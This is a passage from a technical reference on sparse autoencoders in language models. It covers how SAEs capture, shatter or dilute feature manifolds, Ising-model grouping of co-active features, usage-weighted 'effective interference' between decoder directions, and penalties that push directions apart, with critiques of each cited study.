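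This is good evidence that the shapes are alike, but weaker evidence that they have the same cause. The proofs cover word embeddings, and the researchers deleted co-occurrences only for those embeddings. They did not train a language model on altered text to see whether its circle survived.

Some of the structure in Gemma clearly came from its tokenization. Gemma splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations even though they are at least a century apart. The largest component for the states mainly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the others, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. Even for word embeddings, the theory usually predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but not their absolute sizes, because the real table has many negative eigenvalues.

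The theory also does not account for context. "May" is both a month and an ordinary verb, which shifts its position in word embeddings, and the researchers excluded it when they computed the principal components of those embeddings. In Gemma, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the 12 months get closer to forming a circle from layer to layer. Co-occurrence statistics give each word one fixed position, so they cannot explain that change.

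## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders recover known shapes

Outside small networks, researchers usually have to work with an SAE's dictionary, which is a plain list of directions. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, several entries must together represent that circle, but the list doesn't group them. To study how SAEs handle such cases, researchers can start with known shapes and look for them in the learned features.

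Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested whether SAEs recover known shapes in artificial data and in a language model. They point out that an SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve the geometry of the activations, since its output nearly matches its input, so they asked whether people could find that geometry by looking at the features.

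### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

In the simplest account of features, an activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions. Bhalla and colleagues generalise this by letting each term be a point on a manifold:

h = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

Each term comes from a different manifold, and only a few of the network's manifolds contribute to any one input. For a sentence about a red car seen on a Tuesday, the sum might contain a point on a surface of colours and a point on a circle of weekdays. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

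A circle has one intrinsic dimension, because a single angle specifies each point on it, but it lies in a two-dimensional plane. For an SAE, the important number is the dimension k of this surrounding subspace, because the decoder can only add up multiples of fixed directions.

Bhalla and colleagues use the formula to define their terms and do not claim that networks obey it. They are also cautious about the word "manifold", which they describe as partly convention and "partly hope".

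### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE captures a circle if the same two features span the circle's plane and reconstruct every point on it. Their strengths then vary smoothly around the circle, and plotting one against the other shows the shape.

In shattering, each feature covers its own small piece of the shape. Twelve features might each be active on a different 30-degree arc of a circle, so that moving around the circle switches one feature off and the next on. Place cells in animal brains work similarly, each firing in one part of a room.

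In dilution, features cover heavily overlapping parts of the circle. Twenty-four features might each cover a quarter of it, so six are active at any point. No small group accounts for the whole circle, and several features redundantly represent each position.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. All three arrangements can reconstruct a circle well, so the reconstruction error does not show which one an SAE has learned.

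### When a sparse decoder finds the right features

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture must occur under certain conditions. Suppose that exactly k decoder directions span the subspace of a shape, and that the SAE reconstructs the shape with a small error. If the mutual coherence of the dictionary satisfies

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

then an idealised sparse decoder captures the shape with an error of the same order.

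The bound comes from a classical argument about orthogonal matching pursuit, the idealised decoder in the proof. At each step, this method picks the direction whose inner product with the remainder of the input is largest. Suppose the input combines k correct directions, and the largest coefficient is c. The inner product with that coefficient's direction is at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the other terms can cancel at most μc. The inner product with a wrong direction is at most kμc. The method is therefore guaranteed to pick a correct direction if 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which gives the condition above.

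For inputs that contain only one circle, μ must be below 1/3. When four circles are present at once, the decoder has to find eight directions, and the same argument requires μ to be below 1/15.

The theorem guarantees little about trained SAEs. A single pair of nearly parallel decoder directions anywhere in the dictionary violates its condition, and fine tiling produces many such pairs. The theorem also assumes that a suitable group of k directions exists, but doesn't show that training would find it. A trained encoder chooses all its features in one step, which is harder than picking them one by one.

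Signs cause a further difficulty. The proof allows negative strengths, but the strengths in most SAEs are zero or positive. Positive multiples of two directions fill only the wedge between them, so two features cannot cover a circle centred on the origin. However wide the wedge is, they explain less than three quarters of the circle's variance. Three features in the plane can cover it, but among any three directions in a plane, two have a cosine of at least 1/2 in absolute value, which is already too large for the theorem. (A circle that lies off-centre, entirely inside the wedge, avoids the problem.)

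### A benchmark with 48 known shapes

The artificial data contain eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Bhalla and colleagues made six versions of each, centred them and scaled them to the same average size. They then placed each of the 48 shapes in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each test input is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise.

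The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million inputs. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, and they varied this number from 3 to 25. To score an SAE on one shape, they kept only the features whose decoder directions explained the most variance, about as many as the shape has dimensions. They then measured how well these features reconstructed that shape's contribution.

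The score was highest with about four active features. With fewer, each feature represented several unrelated shapes. With many more, the SAE spread each shape over redundant features, so a group with only as many features as the shape has dimensions no longer accounted for it.

A peak in this score is weaker evidence than capture as the researchers define it. The shapes average 2.6 dimensions each, so spanning the four shapes in an input takes between ten and eleven features. An SAE limited to four active features has only one per shape and cannot keep a whole spanning group active on every input.

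The benchmark's data also has less superposition than its name, "manifold superposition", suggests. Counting one dimension for each line segment, the 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so they could just fit into the 128-dimensional space without overlapping. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition by a total greater than the width of the space. The subspaces still overlap because their orientations are random, but activations in a language model are probably much more crowded.

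### Shapes in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model whose activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions. Nobody knows this model's features, so they used labelled texts to trace out shapes. For instance, they completed the sentence "They are … years old" with 99 different ages and recorded the activation at the last token. Nine sets of texts like this gave shapes including a line of temperatures, a circle of weekdays, a helix of years and a curved surface of colours.

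To test whether these shapes affect the model's output, they moved activations along them. They sorted a concept's values into five to ten bins, found the centre of the activations in each bin, and stepped in a straight line from each centre to the next. At each step they shifted the activation of a fixed prompt by the corresponding amount. As they moved along the temperatures, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly, and the probabilities of colour names changed similarly along the colours. This shows that position along the shape affects the output, but because the path between neighbouring centres is straight, it does not test whether the curve between them matters.

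The researchers trained five types of SAE on this layer. The standard type penalises the sum of the feature strengths, and JumpReLU sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero. TopK keeps the strongest features on each input, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest over a batch of inputs. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

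The SAEs did not capture the shapes compactly. Bhalla and colleagues reconstructed each shape from an increasing number of features. Averaged over shapes and SAE types, the explained variance levelled off only when the number of features was well above the shape's dimension. Individual features reconstructed local patches that together covered the shape. The researchers conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

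The conclusion depends on how many dimensions a shape in Llama has. This number is known in the benchmark, but curves in language models tend to ripple through extra dimensions, as Karkada and colleagues showed for the months. Some of the additional features may reconstruct ripples that a flat plot leaves out.

Most SAEs had some year features that were active every ten years, matching the last digit, and others that were active for particular decades. The last-digit features may come from how Llama splits numbers into tokens, as a similar pattern did in Gemma. If so, they are little evidence of how Llama represents time.

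Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another. The decoder directions of different SAEs matched only weakly, as did their activations on random text, but their activations on points from a single manifold matched well. The researchers infer that SAEs capture the same shape even when they divide it up differently, which would explain why two training runs can produce different dictionaries for the same model.

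### Grouping features by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues argue that clustering decoder directions by cosine similarity, an obvious way to find the group of features that a shape is spread over, can fail under both capture and tiling. They say that features that capture a shape may be nearly perpendicular, and that features that tile neighbouring parts of it without overlapping need not have similar directions.

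Their alternative uses only which features are active together. They record each feature as sᵢ = 1 if it is active on an input and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how features i and j depend on each other given all the other features. Suppose features A and C are active together only because both tend to be active with B. A count of co-activations links A with C, but a fitted Ising model can give them a coupling of zero.

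The signs of the couplings also indicate how an SAE represents a shape. Couplings are positive between features that capture the shape, because these are active together, and negative between features that shatter it, because these exclude one another. Dilution gives a mixture of signs, because features that cover the same patch are active together while those on distant patches are not. A search for groups must therefore count strong negative couplings as links too.

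In the benchmark, the couplings formed clean blocks that matched the true shapes when about 8 to 16 features were active. Each input contains four shapes, which together require ten or eleven active features, a number within this range. The reconstruction score, however, had peaked at four active features.

For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperatures), using the three best features for each:

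| Measure | What it compares | Separated the three groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Directions | No |
| Correlation | Activation strengths | No |
| Pointwise mutual information | Co-activation relative to chance | Less cleanly than the best two |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one feature is active given the other | Yes |
| Ising coupling | Co-activation, given all other features | Yes |

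Nine features are a small sample for a general claim about decoder geometry, and having only three per shape may make them especially hard to group by cosine. Three directions spaced evenly around a circle have pairwise cosines of −0.5. With twelve, each direction has a cosine of 0.87 with its nearest neighbours, so a clustering method could link them in a chain.

Conditional co-activation, a simple pairwise count, did as well on the nine features as the Ising model, so the result also does not show that global analysis is better than pairwise analysis. The Ising model is itself pairwise, since it describes the dictionary by one number for each pair of features. Only the fitting of those numbers is global. If three features are related by the exclusive-or rule described earlier, and two of them are independently present on half the inputs, all three couplings are zero. Unlike decoder cosine,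 the successful measures compared how the SAE uses its features and ignored where the directions point.

The Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole BatchTopK dictionary without labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. But many features respond to more than one concept, which blurs the groups. Bhalla and colleagues call such after-the-fact grouping a workaround.

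### How tiling can crowd out rare features

Tiling may also affect which other features an SAE finds. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as dividing a limited number of SAE features among the concepts in the data.

On a circle, extra features can keep lowering the loss even after the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose the decoder directions are evenly spaced and the loss includes a penalty equal to the sum of the feature strengths. A point of length 1 that lies on a direction has a penalty of 1. With four directions, a point midway between two of them needs a strength of 0.71 on each, so its penalty is 1.41. The largest penalty falls to 1.08 with eight directions and 1.01 with 24. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the loss continued to fall until there were dozens of features.

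In this model, concept i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and giving it nᵢ features leaves a loss of nᵢ^(−β). At the best allocation, one more feature would reduce the total loss equally for every concept that has any, which makes nᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N, the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, tiling common manifolds with more features keeps reducing the loss, while rare concepts become rarer quickly. The common manifolds then take most of the features, and the number of concepts found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), a shrinking share of the dictionary.

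One manifold is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common concept was a manifold with a small β and the rest were simple on-or-off features. A dictionary of 100 million features recovered only 3 million concepts.

They do not know whether real SAEs are in this situation, because they do not know how often the true features occur or what shapes those features have. They also found that when the points on a shape varied in length as well as direction, the SAEs did not tile it and the loss levelled off early, which is a reason for optimism.

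A plausible explanation is that an SAE cannot form narrow tiles as easily when the points vary in distance from the origin. A ReLU feature in an SAE is active wherever a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, which in a plane means on one side of a straight line. If all points are equally far from the origin, a line near the edge of the circle cuts off a short arc. If the distances vary, the same line misses the shorter vectors and cuts off a wider arc of the longer ones.

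### The geometry each type of SAE assumes

The shape of the region where a feature is active depends on the type of SAE as well as on the data. Hindupur and colleagues (2025) argued that every encoder assumes a particular geometry of concepts. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) draw on this argument in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* to warn that learned features may reflect the assumption more than the structure of the data.

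Bhalla and colleagues saw the effect on the weekday manifold in Llama. They sampled points from the space around it and coloured each by its most active feature. Standard SAEs divided the space along straight boundaries. TopK SAEs divided it by angle, which makes sense because they depend on the ranking of the features and, biases aside, lengthening a vector does not change that ranking.

Some autoencoders treat dictionary entries as points instead of directions and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of nearby points. This suits a single curved shape but not a sum of shapes. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a colour, each dictionary point has to represent a combination, such as Monday with red. Seven days and twelve colours could require 84 points, while 19 directions might be enough. The average of Monday with red and Thursday with green lies off both manifolds,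 since the midpoint of two points on a circle falls inside the circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such points cannot lie close to either manifold when the two manifolds occupy perpendicular subspaces and the other manifold stays away from the origin.

### The case for individual directions

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that activations are built from a definite set of single directions, called atoms. On this view, SAE features look unstable mainly because the dictionaries are too small or allow too few active features.

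The first theorem gives conditions under which a dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the activations are consistent with only one dictionary. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most K atoms (dictionary entries) with positive strengths, any two different sums of this kind are reliably distinguishable, and the inputs cover every combination of K atoms. Then no other dictionary of this kind can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer active atoms per input, and a dictionary with fewer atoms in total needs at least 2K active atoms on some inputs. A dictionary with the same size and the same K must be identical except for the order of its atoms.

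Real SAEs are too small to have a feature for every atom, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, addresses this case. An SAE with m features that comes close to the lowest possible error recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls as the inverse square of rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only as √m. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

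#### Why features split

Feature splitting seems to contradict the theory, because a broad feature in a small SAE can disappear from a larger one. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of three atoms, for "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one feature for these atoms learns a blend of all three, which is active for every pet. With two features, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no feature is active for both animals. With three, it can learn each atom separately, and the general "pet" feature returns.

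The middle stage changes the geometry of the dictionary. If the pet, cat and dog atoms are perpendicular, "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" have a cosine of 0.5, even though the network does not place cats near dogs. Similar decoder directions, including the clusters that appear on maps of whole dictionaries, may therefore result from the dictionary having too few features.

If pets and cats have fixed strengths, the two blends already reconstruct every input exactly with only one active feature, so the third feature is unnecessary. The separate atoms become useful when the strengths vary independently and the SAE can use two active features at once.

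Peng and colleagues tested the explanation on words beginning with "a", using SAEs trained on Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-2. With 512 features, one feature was active on at least 88 per cent of the words in each of four groups (words beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). With 2,048 features, the closest match was active on all the "ah" words but on fewer than 40 per cent of the words in the other groups. With 131,072 features, one feature was active on at least 93 per cent of the words in every group. The dip at 2,048 features disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest, so the limit on active features seems to have been the main cause.

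As predicted, the median cosine among 22 features for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 features to 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active features, so dictionary size may not account for the whole difference.

Even the ideal theory leaves some cosines undetermined. Suppose a parent atom a is active whenever its child b is, with strengths x and y. For any positive λ,

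xa + yb = (x + λy)a + y(b − λa)

Both sides produce the same activation, and the features on both sides are active on the same inputs. But if a and b are perpendicular unit vectors and λ is 1, the cosine between parent and child is 0 on the left and −0.71 on the right. An SAE could learn either version. For such pairs, researchers can learn something about the model from the pattern of activation that they can't learn from the angle between the decoder directions.

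#### How stable the features are

The theory predicts that SAEs of different sizes share many features. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, where a match means a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. The principal components of the same collections shared a median of 1 per cent.

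Cosines of 0.7 in thousands of dimensions are too high to arise by chance, but they could arise if a larger SAE tiles the same shape more finely. For example, if several narrower features replace one that covers a 60-degree arc of a circle, their directions are all within 30 degrees of the old one, which gives cosines of at least 0.87. Matching features by their activations is a stricter test, because a narrow feature is inactive on much of the arc that the wide one covers. By that measure, 60 and 66 per cent of the features persisted in the two models. At least for these embedding models, this is evidence against the worst case described by Michaud and colleagues, in which new features accumulate on a few common manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues found weaker agreement in a middle layer of a language model, where Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions.

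#### What atoms imply for curved shapes

Peng and colleagues accept that curved shapes exist and argue that atoms can produce them. They selected twelve month-related features from their largest Gemini SAE and recorded their strengths on all 366 dates of a leap year. A principal component analysis of these strengths, without the decoder directions, reproduced the curve that the dates form in the model's embeddings. They found the same for eight colour features. Because they chose the features by hand, the results show that a small group of features can reproduce a shape, but not how often this happens.

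Bhalla and colleagues would describe the same twelve features as tiles. The disagreement is over whether the pieces are the units of the representation or fragments of a larger unit. The existing theorems do not settle this, because a manifold breaks their assumptions. The recovery principle requires the strengths of any active atoms to fill a whole region, which for two atoms is a square of possible values. If the atoms are the two coordinates of a circle, their values are limited to a curve. If the atoms are tiles, those on opposite sides of the circle are never active together, so the inputs do not include every combination of active atoms.

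### Autoencoders that look for manifolds directly

Dooms and colleagues avoid the need to assemble a shape from separate directions. In their bilinear autoencoder, each feature is a quadratic function of the activation vector:

zᵢ = hᵀQᵢh

Here Qᵢ is a symmetric matrix. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane of a circle, the matrix v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ gives z = ⟨v₁, h⟩² + ⟨v₂, h⟩². This is the squared length of the activation within the plane, which is the same at every point of a circle centred on the origin. A single feature can therefore respond to the whole circle, and the eigenvectors of its matrix show which plane the circle lies in. For a sphere, the matrix must have rank 3 rather than 2.

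The autoencoder reconstructs the table of products hhᵀ instead of h. Like the frame operator, this table loses the sign of h, since h and −h produce the same products. A feature's matrix also gives only the subspace and a region within it. A circle, a filled disc and a few separate clusters can all have the same rank-2 matrix, so researchers still have to plot the activations to tell which shape is present.

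Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. In the atomic version, each feature uses a single direction. In the composite version, a feature can combine several directions, but a limit keeps most of the possible combinations at zero. The quadratic version has no such limit. On every layer they tested, the quadratic version reconstructed best and the atomic version worst. This order is expected because each version includes the stricter ones as special cases. The size of the gaps is more informative, and Dooms and colleagues take it as evidence that many concepts spread over several dimensions.

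At layer 18, five dimensions described most of the composite features well. Many features needed only one, but there was a long tail of more complicated cases. Without the limit, most features used nearly all the available dimensions, so low-dimensional shapes appeared only when the training favoured them. In plots of individual features, years lay along several lines in a shared subspace, the tokens of "U.S." formed separate clusters, and uses of the word "drug" spread out between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

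The individual features changed with the strength of the sparsity penalty. Between autoencoders that differed only in this penalty, matched features agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, but the subspaces spanned by all the features agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. Some of the agreement between subspaces is unavoidable, because any autoencoder that reconstructs the same activations well has to keep much of the same subspace. Dooms and colleagues have not yet removed or altered these features inside the model, so it is unknown whether Qwen uses the shapes they describe.

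## Observations: how pairs of learned features interact in use

Bhalla and colleagues successfully grouped nine features from Llama by co-activation, but not by decoder cosine. The cosine measures how much two features could interfere, and co-activation measures how often they are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) combines both measures into one number per pair, called effective interference. The paper makes the strongest recent case for improving pairwise measurement rather than replacing it.

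### Weighting an overlap by its use

Let vᵢ and vⱼ be two decoder directions of length 1, and zᵢ and zⱼ the strengths an SAE assigns to them. Their effective interference is

Iᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ E[zᵢzⱼ]

where E is the average over inputs. For pairs that are sometimes active together, this is a product of three factors:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the cosine, π is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and M is the average of zᵢzⱼ on those inputs.

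Suppose one pair of features has a cosine of 0.02, is active together on 10% of inputs, and has an M of 1. Its effective interference is 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.002. A second pair has a cosine of 0.3 and an M of 4 but is active together on only 0.1% of inputs, so its effective interference is 0.3 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.0012. Sorting by cosine would rank the second pair far above the first, even though the first contributes more interference on average. If the second pair were never active together, its effective interference would be zero at any cosine.

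The definition comes from the squared length of a sum. When both features are active,

‖zᵢvᵢ + zⱼvⱼ‖² = zᵢ² + zⱼ² + 2⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩zᵢzⱼ

and the average of the last term is 2Iᵢⱼ. SAE strengths are usually zero or positive, so the sign of Iᵢⱼ is the sign of the cosine. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive and negative ones destructive. This is a weaker sense of "constructive" than in Prieto and colleagues' work on word occurrences, where the overlap helped to reconstruct a feature, so the terms used here are positive and negative.

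If E[zᵢzⱼ] were the same for every pair, effective interference would be proportional to the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix. Measuring interference by geometry alone therefore means assuming that all pairs are used alike.

Effective interference still describes two features at a time. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features can jointly activate a feature in a later layer even when each has a low cosine with it, an effect that no average over single pairs would reveal.

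### Four ways to accommodate interference

Interference also distorts the strengths that an SAE's encoder assigns. For example, if two decoder directions v₁ and v₂ have a cosine of 0.3 and the activation is h = v₁ + v₂, both strengths should be 1. An encoder that reads each feature with that feature's decoder direction assigns 1.3 to both, so the reconstruction is 30 per cent too long.

Costa and Tolooshams write this as a balance. Let uᵢ be the encoder vector for feature i, aᵢ its bias, and r = h − Vz the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct (leaving out the constant offset). Substituting h = Vz + r into zᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, h⟩ + aᵢ gives, for every active feature,

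0 = (⟨uᵢ, vᵢ⟩ − 1)zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩zⱼ + aᵢ + ⟨uᵢ, r⟩

The second term is the cross-talk from other features, and the remaining terms have to cancel it. If the strengths are the best possible for the active directions, r is perpendicular to those directions, so the last term is zero whenever uᵢ is parallel to vᵢ. There are then four ways to cancel the cross-talk.

If uᵢ = vᵢ and there is no bias, only the cross-talk is left, so it has to be zero. When the strengths of a given set of active features vary enough, zero cross-talk requires all the directions in that set to be perpendicular to each other. Features that are never active together can overlap freely.

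A bias of −0.3 corrects both readings in the example. But the bias is fixed, so it removes only the average cross-talk. If feature 2 is absent, the reading of feature 1 falls to 0.7.

**Encoder gain.** The encoder vector can keep its direction but shrink to 1/1.3 (about 0.77) of its length. Feature 1's reading then stays correct if both strengths double, but it is again too low when feature 2 is absent.

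An SAE can use different encoder and decoder directions for the same feature. The encoder vector u₁ = (v₁ − 0.3v₂)/0.91 is perpendicular to v₂ and has an inner product of 1 with v₁, so it recovers feature 1's activation correctly regardless of feature 2's, while the decoder directions keep their cosine of 0.3. However, the ideal encoder vectors depend on which features are active, and the SAE has only one encoder vector per feature. When there are more features than dimensions, no single choice of encoder vectors is ideal for every set of active features.

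For the first route, Costa and Tolooshams also show how training gets there. With uᵢ = vᵢ, directions of length 1, no bias and exactly two active features, a small training step of size η changes the cosine by about

−2ηρᵢⱼ‖zᵢvᵢ − zⱼvⱼ‖²

The step shrinks the cosine towards zero only on inputs where both features are active, so it has the most effect on pairs that often occur together. The proof covers one input at a time and assumes the step is too small to change which features are active.

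The pressure depends on the directions having length 1. In the two-feature network from Prieto and colleagues' argument, where the squared lengths add up to 1 and the features always have equal strength, the corresponding formula for vectors whose lengths can vary implies that any positive cosine grows. This fits their finding that weight decay, which shortens the vectors, favours arrangements that rely on correlation.

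### Experiments on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on 200 million tokens, with 16,384 features and about 40 active per token. They trained each type in several versions. The strictest, called tied, used the decoder directions as encoder vectors with no bias. Others added a bias, a gain or both, and the untied version learned its encoder vectors independently.

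In the tied SAEs, the sum of squared geometric overlaps across the dictionary rose during training, while squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Local pressure on co-active pairs would produce this pattern. The rise alone is weak evidence for that pressure because training started from random directions. With this many features in 768 dimensions, the expected sum for random directions is only about 5 per cent above the minimum possible, so it could have fallen only slightly.

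The fall is more informative, but any of the three factors in effective interference could have caused it. A plot of the trained tied SAEs supports the geometric explanation, because the pairs with the largest π × M had cosines near zero or slightly below it. In the less constrained versions, some of the pairs with the largest π × M had positive cosines.

The learned biases and gains closely matched the values that the balance predicts from the average cross-talk, with the best match for TopK and BatchTopK. But the prediction is an algebraic identity apart from the term with r, so a good match mainly confirms that this term is small. It doesn't show that training produced these biases because they cancel cross-talk.

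In the untied SAEs, heavily used pairs leaned towards positive cosines between their decoder directions, while the inner product of one feature's encoder vector with the other's decoder direction stayed near zero. The encoder had largely stopped the features from disturbing each other's readings, so the decoder directions could go on overlapping. (This is a pattern over many pairs and doesn't establish that the encoder is ideal for any particular set of active features.)

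Reconstruction also improved. The tied SAEs left 10 to 13 per cent of the variance unexplained. Adding one bias per feature lowered this to about 9 per cent, and untying the encoder lowered it to between 8 and 9 per cent.

Interactions between features account for a large share of the reconstruction's energy, meaning its average squared length. In the untied SAEs, the magnitudes of the positive and negative cross-terms added up to about 40–50 per cent of the energy, and their net contribution was about 15–25 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, the positive terms contribute roughly a third of the energy and the negative terms subtract about an eighth. In the tied SAEs the two nearly cancelled, so the net contribution can be small even when the interactions are large.

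Costa and Tolooshams saw similar patterns in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits and in SAEs that others had trained on Pythia and Gemma 2 2B. Most of their experiments used a single random seed, but they measured total interference over training with three. The totals were stable across seeds, but many of the individual pairs behind them were not reproduced, because only 16 to 61 per cent of directions, depending on the type of SAE, had a match with a cosine above 0.7 in another run.

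Individual pairs are also hard to measure. With 40 of 16,384 features active on each token, the average pair is active together on about 6 tokens in a million. The test set used here has 2 million tokens, so it contains about 12 examples of the average pair from which to estimate M.

### What a cross-term does not show

A positive cross-term makes the reconstruction longer, which is an improvement only if it was too short. The squared error is

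E‖h − ĥ‖² = E‖ĥ‖² − 2E⟨h, ĥ⟩ + E‖h‖²

and cross-terms appear directly only in the first part. Costa and Tolooshams state plainly that the sign of a cross-term doesn't establish any benefit to reconstruction, meaning or behaviour.

They also stress that the measure describes how an SAE divides up the activations, not how the network's true features interact. In an extreme case, an SAE might replace one feature with two identical copies, each at half the strength. The reconstruction would be exactly the same, but half of that feature's energy would now count as positive interference between the copies. If each copy instead covered a different half of the inputs at full strength, their effective interference would be zero. A good deal of the 40–50 per cent figure could therefore come from redundancy in the dictionary rather than relations between concepts, and the measure cannot separate the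 two.

### Penalties that push directions apart

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce overlap during training by adding a penalty on high cosines between decoder directions. The penalty is meant to prevent feature absorption and feature composition. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate in arbitrary cases. For example, a feature for words starting with "e" does not activate on "elephant" because a feature for that word activates instead. In composition, one feature stands for a combination such as "red square". If "red" and "square" are perpendicular, an equal blend of them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the penalty discourages it.

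At each training step, the method divides the features at random into blocks of 8,192. It finds each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature in its block, squares it, and adds the average of these squares to the loss. The penalty therefore acts on each feature and its nearest neighbour in the block, whether or not the two are ever active together.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and 70 active, Korznikov and colleagues report 65 per cent less absorption and 15 per cent less composition than in traditional SAEs. They also found that 9 per cent of the features were distinct, meaning that they had no counterpart with a cosine of 0.2 or more in a BatchTopK SAE, compared with 1.5 per cent for BatchTopK. Removing misleading clues from a classifier by switching off SAE features worked 6 per cent better. Training took 4 to 11 per cent longer, and reconstruction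 was slightly worse. Results for layer 20 show the trade-offs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Mean cosine with nearest neighbour | Absorption rate | Score for removing misleading clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.385 |

Some of the gains follow almost directly from the penalty. In a space this large, nearly all random directions would count as distinct. They would also do well on the composition test, which measures how well a second SAE can rebuild the decoder directions from shared parts. The lower absorption is better evidence, since the test for it depends on when features are active. However, the Matryoshka SAE had far less absorption than OrtSAE despite slightly more overlap, so pushing directions apart is not the most effective remedy for absorption.

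The penalty also applies to overlap that carries information. If twelve features tile a circle without overlapping, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87 but an effective interference of zero, and the penalty would still push them apart. Korznikov and colleagues did not test what happens to such shapes.

The best argument for orthogonality concerns interventions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *Superposition Without Interference?* that if someone raises feature i by δ, a simple readout of feature k moves by δ⟨vₖ, vᵢ⟩, even if the two features never occur together in ordinary text. Low effective interference therefore does not prevent this. They trained an SAE with a penalty, at each step, on all the squared overlaps in a random sample of 1,024 features, and then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around it. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems did not change significantly. Their bound on the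 total error is less general. In its simplest form, it assumes that the active features are a uniformly random set with independent strengths, in which case all pairs are used alike and geometry is enough.

Other methods are more selective. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises a direction when a second SAE can rebuild it from a few parts, on the grounds that OrtSAE treats all pairs alike regardless of meaning. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) selects active features one at a time, so its dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as they aren't active on the same input.

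*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from each feature's nearest neighbour, as OrtSAE does, but bases its penalty on how the pair is used. For each feature, it takes the square root of the summed squared strengths over a batch. A concept with strength 1 on 100 inputs gives 10 if one feature represents it, but a total of 14.1 if two features cover 50 inputs each. *C2R* weights this total by the pair's squared cosine, if the cosine is positive, so unrelated features stay separate. Two features that split a concept this way are never active together, so their effective interference is zero and does not reveal the redundancy that *C2R* penalises.

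### A usage-weighted frame operator

The same code statistics that weight a pair can also weight the frame operator. The derivation that follows is this reference's own.

Leave out the SAE's constant offset, so that ĥ = z₁v₁ + … + zₙvₙ. Multiply ĥ by its own transpose and average over inputs:

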